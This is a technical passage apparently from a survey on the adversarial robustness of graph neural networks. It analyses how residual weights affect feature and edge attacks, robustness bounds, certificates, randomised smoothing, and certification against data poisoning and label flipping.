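The tests do not include attacks designed against AirGNN's own update. Nettack's surrogate model has no residual connection, and AirGNN was not among the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked adaptively. According to the notes published with the code, *AirGNN* (2021), the model works under both poisoning and evasion, however the attacker changes the features. In the paper's comparisons, though, features are corrupted only after training.

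The formula suggests that an adaptive attacker would push a node's features toward a particular wrong class, whereas random noise usually points in an unhelpful direction. The cap limits the length of the input's pull but not its direction. The attacker would gain nothing by going far beyond the cap, since a corrupted input pulls no harder there than just past it. Corrupting the neighbours instead would make a clean node look like an outlier, and AirGNN would then reduce the weight of its correct input.

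Later models with node-specific residuals may lack AirGNN's protection. Shirzadi and colleagues compute each node's residual weight from its initial features, so an attacker who controls the features also influences how much of them the network restores. Their PageRank variant avoids this because its weights depend only on the edges, but it gives most nodes a residual weight of 0.7 to 0.9. At 0.8, a single averaging step gives the wrong result once the corrupted value exceeds a quarter of the neighbours' value in size. DRGCN compares a node's current representation with its initial one, as AirGNN does, but clean training data contain no corrupted examples from which to learn the same response.

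### Bounds on feature attacks

Abbahaddou and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the harm that a feature attack can do. They define a model's vulnerability as the probability that a perturbation within the budget moves its output by more than a threshold $\sigma$. For a GCN with $L$ layers, and an attack that shifts each node's features by at most $\epsilon$, the vulnerability is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|\right)\max_u \hat w_u .$$

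The norm $\|W^{(l)}\|$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$'s weights can stretch a difference, and $\hat w_u$ is the total weight of all walks that start at node $u$, with edges weighted as in the propagation matrix.

The proof tracks a difference in the features through the network. Each layer spreads the difference along the edges and multiplies it by at most the norm of the weights, and the usual nonlinearities cannot enlarge it. This bounds how far any node's output can move after $L$ layers. Markov's inequality then turns the bound into a probability, since a non-negative quantity exceeds $\sigma$ with probability at most its average divided by $\sigma$. The bound is stronger than the probabilistic result because it holds for every perturbation within the budget, including a deliberate attack, and if it is below $\sigma$ the vulnerability is zero. It is not a robustness certificate,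 which guarantees that a particular prediction will not change.

The bound is the reason for GCORN's design. Orthonormal weights have a spectral norm of 1, meaning they never lengthen a vector, so the product does not grow with depth. Abbahaddou and colleagues also infer that sparse graphs are safer because features travel along fewer walks, but this does not hold in general. If every node has the same number of neighbours, each row of $S$ sums to 1, and $\hat w_u$ is 1 however dense the graph is. It rises above 1 for nodes that have far more edges than their neighbours.

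Their bound for the graph isomorphism network, a second architecture that sums over neighbours instead of averaging, is less useful. It includes a term that depends on the size of the features and the largest degree but not on $\epsilon$, so the bound stays positive even when the attacker changes nothing.

Neither bound covers a model with an initial residual, but the same argument extends to one. Suppose that every layer's weights have norm $s$, that propagation takes true averages, and that the residual passes through the same weights, as in GCNII. If $c_l$ is the cap on the difference after $l$ layers, relative to $\epsilon$, then

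$$c_{l+1}=s\big[(1-\alpha)c_l+\alpha\big],\qquad c_0=1 .$$

Without a residual, the cap is $s^l$. At $s=1$, the cap is 1 at every depth for both models, so it favors neither. At $s=0.5$, the cap falls to 0.001 after ten layers without a residual, but levels off at 0.09 with a residual of $\alpha=0.1$. At $s=2$, it grows to 1,024 after ten layers without a residual and to about 446 with one, because the features restored in later layers pass through fewer weight matrices. When the weights shrink the signal, the residual keeps the network sensitive to corruption for the same reason that it prevents collapse.

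Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, extend the bound to cover the starting weights and the number of training epochs. They observe that in a GCN the features enter directly only at the first propagation, whereas altered edges take effect at every step. An initial residual removes that difference because it feeds corrupted features back in at every layer. Their bound multiplies each layer's weight norms by $2^t$ after $t$ epochs, though they note that growth can be much slower with a small learning rate. The bound supports starting with small weights and avoiding overlong training, but it is too loose to be useful for any particular network, since $2^t$ has 61 digits at 200 epochs.

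All of these bounds let the attacker change every node at once, which hides the main effect of the residual. It shifts a node's dependence from its neighbours' features to its own. In the ring of four nodes, after many steps, the output of a node draws on the four inputs in these shares:

| Source of the input | No residual | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The node itself | 25% | 34% | 66% |
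| Each adjacent node | 25% | 23% | 14% |
| The opposite node | 25% | 20% | 6% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so an attacker who corrupts all four nodes equally does the same harm in every case. Compared with no residual, $\alpha=0.5$ more than doubles the harm from an attacker who can corrupt only the target, and reduces the harm from one who can corrupt only an adjacent node to a little over half.

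## Certificates: what is guaranteed and how it depends on α

A robustness certificate guarantees that a prediction will stay the same under any change to the input within a stated budget. A model that withstands every known attack doesn't have this guarantee, because a new attack may still succeed.

For every node, exact methods either prove that it is robust or find an attack that works. Incomplete methods can fail to certify a robust node, so a low share of certified nodes may be due to the method rather than the model. This complicates comparisons between residual weights, because an incomplete method may be looser at one weight than at another.

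Studies report the certified ratio, which is the share of test nodes whose predictions have a certificate, and certified accuracy, which is the share whose predictions are both certified and correct.

### The worst graph for a PageRank model

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, gave the first certificates against edge changes. They use the exact PageRank limit of APPNP but replace $S$ with $D^{-1}A$, so each node takes a plain average over its neighbours. Their α is the neighbours' weight, which is one minus the residual weight. The figures below use the residual weight.

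Let $m_u$ be the margin at node $u$ before propagation, meaning the MLP's score for one class minus its score for a rival class. After propagation, the margin at node $v$ is

$$M_v=\sum_u \pi_{vu}\,m_u ,$$

where $\pi_{vu}$ is the personalised PageRank score of node $u$ as seen from $v$. The MLP reads no edges, so an attacker who changes edges after training can alter only the scores $\pi_{vu}$, and the margin is linear in them. The same margin also satisfies

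$$M_v=\alpha\,m_v+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{average of }M_u\text{ over the neighbours of }v .$$

The second form shows what the attacker should do. Linking $v$ to a node whose margin is below the current average lowers $M_v$, and so does cutting a link to a node above the average. If each node has its own budget of changes, the worst graph comes from repeating three steps:

1. Compute every $M_u$ on the current graph.
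2. At each node, pick the most harmful changes that its budget allows.
3. Rebuild the graph with those changes, and stop when the picks no longer change.

This is policy iteration, a standard method for sequential decision problems, with nodes as states and choices of edges as actions. Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that it finds the true worst case, even though the number of possible graphs grows exponentially with the number of changeable edges. With 10,000 changeable edges, it finished in a few rounds and a few seconds.

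The most harmful changes are the same whichever node the attacker targets, because giving any node low-margin neighbours helps the attacker. One run per ordered pair of classes therefore covers the whole graph, or 42 runs for seven classes.

This method does not work with a global budget, which caps changes across the whole graph, because changes made at one node leave fewer for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that the problem becomes W[1]-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely even for small budgets. They instead compute a lower limit on the worst margin. They add a switch node for each changeable edge, which makes the problem almost a linear program, and replace the constraints that count changes with one looser linear constraint. A positive limit certifies the node, while a negative one is inconclusive.

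### What the input share guarantees by itself

The residual weight gives a simpler guarantee that needs no search. Because a PageRank walk jumps home with probability α at every step, the home node keeps a weight of at least α, and the remaining $1-\alpha$ falls on some mixture of nodes that the attacker may influence. No mixture can be worse than putting all of it on the node with the lowest margin, so for every possible set of edges

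$$M_v\;\ge\;\alpha\,m_v+(1-\alpha)\min_u m_u .$$

The bound also holds for APPNP with a finite number of steps, provided that propagation takes true averages and does not use $S$.

If the lowest margin is negative, the right-hand side is positive only when the node's own margin exceeds $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the absolute value of the lowest margin.

| Residual weight α | Own margin needed, relative to the worst opposing margin |
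|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.15 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |

With α between 0.05 and 0.2, the range that suits APPNP on citation networks, few nodes could meet this condition. A single node with an extreme score also weakens the bound for every other node. Applying the softmax before propagation would limit this effect, since margins between probabilities cannot go below −1. A node would then be certified against any number of edge changes if its own margin exceeded $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is possible only for α above one half.

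The ring of four nodes shows that an attacker can reach the bound. Let the first two nodes have margin +1 and the others −1, and let each node change one of its own links. The first node cuts its link to the second and keeps its link to the fourth. The third and fourth nodes keep only their links to each other, so a walk that leaves the first node stays on those two until it jumps back to the first node. The first node's margin is therefore $\alpha-(1-\alpha)=2\alpha-1$, which is positive only when the residual weight $\alpha$ is above one half, the same threshold as in the bound.

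This attack treats links as one-way, as Bojchevski and Günnemann do. The first node keeps its link to the fourth although the fourth has cut its link to the first. In a friendship network, cutting a link removes it for both people. If links are two-way, the worst attack with one change per node cuts the link between the first two nodes and leaves a margin of $(3\alpha-1)/(3-\alpha)$, which is positive when the residual weight $\alpha$ is above one third. A certificate for one-way links is therefore valid for a two-way graph but can understate the model's robustness.

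### Certified shares on citation networks

Bojchevski and Günnemann certified predictions on Cora-ML and Citeseer with a residual weight of 0.15 and 20 labelled nodes per class. Each node's budget grew with its degree. In the setting they used for robust training, the budget went up to one change fewer than the node's number of links. They kept a spanning tree fixed in every test so that each node could reach every other.

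Bojchevski and Günnemann found that raising the residual weight considerably increased the share of certified nodes. Accuracy fell by at most 0.5% for any weight they tried, and they recommend setting the weight as high as accuracy allows. In Zhu and colleagues' attack experiments, by contrast, APPNP lost ten points of accuracy on Cora at a residual weight of 0.9. Bojchevski and Günnemann probably tried only weights well below 0.9.

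Far more nodes had certificates when the attacker could only delete edges than when the attacker could also add them, which is consistent with Nettack's tendency to add edges. Certificates were also more common for nodes that shared a class with most nodes within two hops. Label propagation, which spreads the known labels and ignores node features, was much less robust than the PageRank model. Its unlabelled nodes have no information of their own for a residual connection to preserve.

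Training can also raise robustness without changing α. Bojchevski and Günnemann added the worst-case margin to the training objective. This is easy because the margin's gradient consists of the PageRank scores from the certificate. The certified share rose by about 13% at the budget they trained for. On Citeseer, the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the version of the objective.

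The linear formula doesn't extend to networks with learned weights and nonlinearities between propagation steps. Exact methods for these networks have to use a solver to search through possible perturbations. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) reports a solver that settled 2,688 of 2,708 cases on Cora, one for each paper in the dataset, for a network that sums over neighbours. Two earlier tools settled 1,679 and 1,716. Such solvers can certify a GCN exactly on small graphs, but the results compare ways of aggregating neighbours, not residual weights.

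### Votes over random graphs

Randomised smoothing can be applied to any model without access to its internals. It makes many random copies of the graph by deleting some edges and adding others, classifies the node on each copy, and certifies the majority vote rather than the original model's prediction.

The simplest version only deletes edges. Suppose it deletes each edge with probability 0.8 and 99% of the votes go to one class. If an attacker adds three false edges, all three disappear in $0.8^3$, or 51.2%, of the random copies, and those copies look exactly like random copies of the clean graph. So at least 99% of 51.2% of the votes, or 50.7%, still go to the original class, which keeps its majority. With four false edges, the guaranteed share drops to 41%, and the certificate no longer holds.

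The vote shares are estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability. It covers changes made after training.

The residual weight affects this calculation only through the votes. A model that relies heavily on each node's own features gives nearly the same answer on every random copy. Zhu and colleagues compared models this way, with random changes to edges only. They summarised each model by its accumulated certification, which is the share of test nodes that are both correctly classified and certified, summed over all combinations of added and deleted edges except no change at all.

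| Model on Cora | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Accumulated certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.1% | 74.36% | 1.40 |
| GPR-GNN | 81.8% | 74.90% | 4.42 |
| APPNP | 72.9% | 71.97% | 10.11 |

APPNP's score is seven times the GCN's, but its accuracy is 2.4 points lower when both models use smoothing. Dividing each score by accuracy shows that a correctly classified node has certificates, on average, for about 14 combinations of changes with APPNP, six with GPR-GNN and two with the GCN.

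Smoothing lowered the GCN's accuracy by almost nine points but hardly lowered APPNP's. Randomly deleting and adding edges evidently changed few of APPNP's predictions, which suggests that APPNP kept the residual weight of 0.9 from the attack experiments. GPR-GNN falls between the two.

An MLP is a demanding baseline because it ignores edges, so it votes the same way on every copy and gets a certificate for every combination of changes that the method can certify. APPNP's score of 10.11 at 72% accuracy requires at least 15 combinations, since each can add at most 0.72. At the 64.6% accuracy that Zhu and colleagues measured on Cora, an MLP would score at least 9.7, and it would overtake APPNP if the method could certify even one more combination. A model without a graph could thus achieve much of APPNP's lead over the GCN in this test. The stronger argument for APPNP is its accuracy, which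 is about seven points higher than the MLP's.

*AuditVotes* (2025) improves this kind of smoothing for edge changes by repairing the random copies and filtering which ones vote. Its proof depends on the number of edges in which two graphs differ, so it too does not use the model's residual weight.

### Poisoned features and backdoors

The PageRank formula also applies to feature changes made after training. With the edges fixed, corrupting the target's features lowers $M_v$ by $\pi_{vv}$ times the drop in the target's own margin. Since $\pi_{vv}$ is at least α, a larger residual weight weakens this guarantee.

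Poisoned training features are harder to handle because they also change the learned weights. A certificate has to cover every model that training could produce from a permitted version of the data. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) gives such a certificate for very wide networks. Its method, QPCert, replaces the network with a simpler learner that has the same training outcome.

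The replacement uses the neural tangent kernel, a number $Q_{ij}$ for each pair of nodes that measures how strongly a training step on one node moves the prediction for the other. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant during training. If the network also trains with the soft-margin loss, it ends up with the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classical classifier that predicts by a weighted sum over the labelled nodes:

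$$f(t)=\sum_{i}y_i\,a_i\,Q_{ti},\qquad 0\le a_i\le C .$$

Here $y_i$ is the label, +1 or −1, training chooses the weights $a_i$, and $C$ is a setting that limits them.

QPCert then proceeds as follows:

1. It works out how far the permitted feature changes can move each kernel entry, which gives an interval for every $Q_{ij}$.
2. It writes the conditions that the optimal weights $a_i$ must satisfy as constraints, so that retraining becomes part of one optimisation problem.
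3. It uses yes-or-no variables, two for each labelled node, to record whether a weight sits at one of its limits.
4. It replaces the products of weights and kernel entries with linear constraints based on the intervals.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle when it is small. If the lowest possible value of the product of $f(t)$ and the sign of the original prediction is above zero, no permitted poisoning can change the prediction.

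For APPNP with one hidden layer, the kernel is $Q=PKP^\top$, where $K$ is the kernel of its MLP and $P$ is the PageRank matrix. The residual weight $\alpha$ affects $Q$ only through $P$. At $\alpha=1$, $P$ is the identity, so $Q=K$. At smaller $\alpha$, each kernel entry averages over the features of many nodes around the pair. This dilutes the effect of a corrupted node but also spreads it to more pairs.

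The main tests used binary tasks. One of them, Cora-MLb, consists of the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with 1,235 papers, 20 of them labelled, and features that a language model computed from the abstracts. The attacker could change each feature value by at most δ. When the attacker could poison every labelled node, all the GNNs had much higher certified accuracy than the MLP. The MLP learns only from the features of those 20 papers, while a GNN also uses the clean features of their neighbours. Most GNNs also did better than the MLP under backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test node.

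Poisoning only unlabelled nodes gives the MLP an advantage, since it never trains on them. Almost all the GNNs still had higher certified accuracy than the MLP on Cora-MLb up to a δ of about 0.1. In this setting, increasing APPNP's residual weight lowered certified accuracy when δ was below about 0.1 and raised it when δ was larger.

A likely explanation is that the useful evidence from neighbours outweighs small corruptions but not large ones. When corruptions are large, the residual limits how much of them a node receives from its neighbours. The same kind of reversal appeared in random graphs, where denser graphs had higher certified accuracy against small changes and lower accuracy against large ones.

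The reversal with α appeared only when the attacker poisoned unlabelled nodes. It did not appear on Cora-MLb when the attacker poisoned labelled nodes or used backdoors. The curve is also less reliable at large δ, because QPCert is incomplete. It lets each kernel entry vary independently within its interval, whereas a real change to one node's features moves many entries together. Gosch and colleagues compared the certificates with a gradient-based attack and found them tight at small δ and looser at large δ. If the looseness differs between residual weights, it could shift the point where the curves cross.

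The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks. A finite network's output gets closer to that of the infinite-width network as width grows, and the certificate holds with high probability if the network is wide enough. Certifying one node took up to a minute on the binary tasks and up to ten hours on the full seven-class Cora-ML. On the seven-class task, when 5% of unlabelled nodes could be poisoned, only a GCN without nonlinearities had higher certified accuracy than the MLP.

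### Flipped labels

An attacker can also change only the training labels. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) adapts the kernel approach to this threat. The graph and features are fixed, so the kernel is known. Each remaining product involves a label, and because labels take only two values, the linear program can represent these products exactly. The certificates are therefore exact for infinitely wide networks, which makes comparisons between architectures more reliable than with QPCert.

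A sample-wise certificate lets the attacker choose a different set of label flips for each test node. A collective certificate requires one set of flips for all test nodes, which matches practice because the model is trained once. With four of 20 labels flipped on Cora-MLb, the sample-wise method certified no GNN predictions, while the collective method certified more than 40% of them for several architectures.

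Two of the GCN variants add the input features back. Skip-α restores a fixed share of the transformed input after each propagation, much like GCNII without its identity mapping. Skip-PC adds the input before each propagation, which then mixes each node's restored features with its neighbours'. The table gives collective certified ratios in per cent for 20 labelled nodes. The synthetic graph has 200 nodes in two classes.

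| Dataset | Labels flipped | GCN | Skip-α | Skip-PC | APPNP | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-MLb | 1 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 84.4 | 89.6 | 66.0 |
| Cora-MLb | 2 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 62.4 | 44.0 |
| Cora-MLb | 10 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 17.2 |
| Citeseer, two classes | 1 | 65.6 | 75.6 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 |
| Citeseer, two classes | 2 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 59.2 | 50.8 | 43.2 |
| Citeseer, two classes | 10 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 18.4 |
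| Synthetic graph | 1 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 83.6 | 76.1 |
| Synthetic graph | 2 | 67.0 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 60.8 | 50.7 |
| Synthetic graph | 10 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 8.9 |

Sabanayagam and colleagues conclude that GCNs with skip connections certify at least as well as plain GCNs. The table supports this for Skip-PC, but Skip-α is clearly ahead only on Citeseer with one flipped label. Scores varied by several points between runs, and by as much as 12 points for the plain GCN in that setting.

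The Citeseer comparison is also confounded by differences in $C$, which was 0.75 for the plain GCN, three times the value for Skip-α and ten times the value for Skip-PC. In the QPCert experiments, Gosch and colleagues found that changing $C$ hardly affected accuracy but could strongly affect robustness. On the synthetic graph, where all three GCN variants had the same $C$, Skip-PC was still ahead of the plain GCN, but Skip-α was not.

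The six-class version of Citeseer is a fairer test of Skip-α because all variants again shared one value of $C$. Flipping one of the 120 labels cut the plain GCN's sample-wise certified accuracy from 66% to 10.7%. Skip-α, with a residual weight of 0.5, kept 20.0%, and Skip-PC kept 20.3%. A GCN without nonlinearities kept 35.3%, so removing the nonlinearity helped more than either skip connection.

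APPNP's lead on Cora-MLb is not evidence that the residual helps, because tuning set its residual weight to zero on that dataset. When Sabanayagam and colleagues varied the weight, lower values gave higher certified ratios up to intermediate numbers of label flips and lower ratios beyond that. The MLP, which ignores neighbours, is the extreme case of this pattern, with the lowest ratio in every row with one or two flips and the highest in every row with ten. Relying on neighbours appears to help when most labels are correct and to spread the damage when half of them may be wrong.

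Sabanayagam and colleagues also compared networks with one, two and four hidden layers. Extra layers usually lowered certified ratios or left them unchanged, with or without skip connections. The one exception was the plain GCN on Cora-MLb, where four layers did better than one against small numbers of flips, although two did worse.

The exact method is practical only for graphs up to the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer. The solver needs three binary variables per labelled node, and a collective certificate for 50 test nodes on Cora-MLb took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days.

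### Certificates by dividing the training data

None of these methods covers edges altered before training, which did the most harm in the Metattack experiments. Newer certificates cover them by dividing the data and voting. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the edges into groups, train one GNN on each group and combine the predictions by vote. Each altered edge falls in one group, so it can change only one vote. If 60 of 80 networks predict one class and 20 another, the prediction is guaranteed not to change with up to 19 altered edges.

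Using more groups allows larger guarantees, up to half the number of groups, but each network then sees fewer edges. On Cora-ML, splitting the edges into more than 50 groups left almost no links within a group, and the networks performed like an MLP, which needs no certificate against edge changes. Splitting the labels also lowers accuracy: with 80 groups, the vote of GCNs reached only about 40%, compared with 79% for one GCN trained on all the labels. The method therefore adds predicted links and labels to each group before training.

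The results were similar with GCN, GAT and APPNP as the voting networks. The guarantee depends on the vote counts, so α affects it only through the networks' predictions. Two related voting methods also leave out α. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) certifies node predictions against perturbations of up to 25 changes. In *AGNNCert* (2025), using more subgraphs gives larger guarantees but lower clean accuracy.

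The method from 2026 assigns each edge to a group by a fixed calculation on the features of the two nodes it joins. An attacker who could also change a node's features could move all of its edges to other groups at once, so the guarantee holds only while the features stay unchanged.
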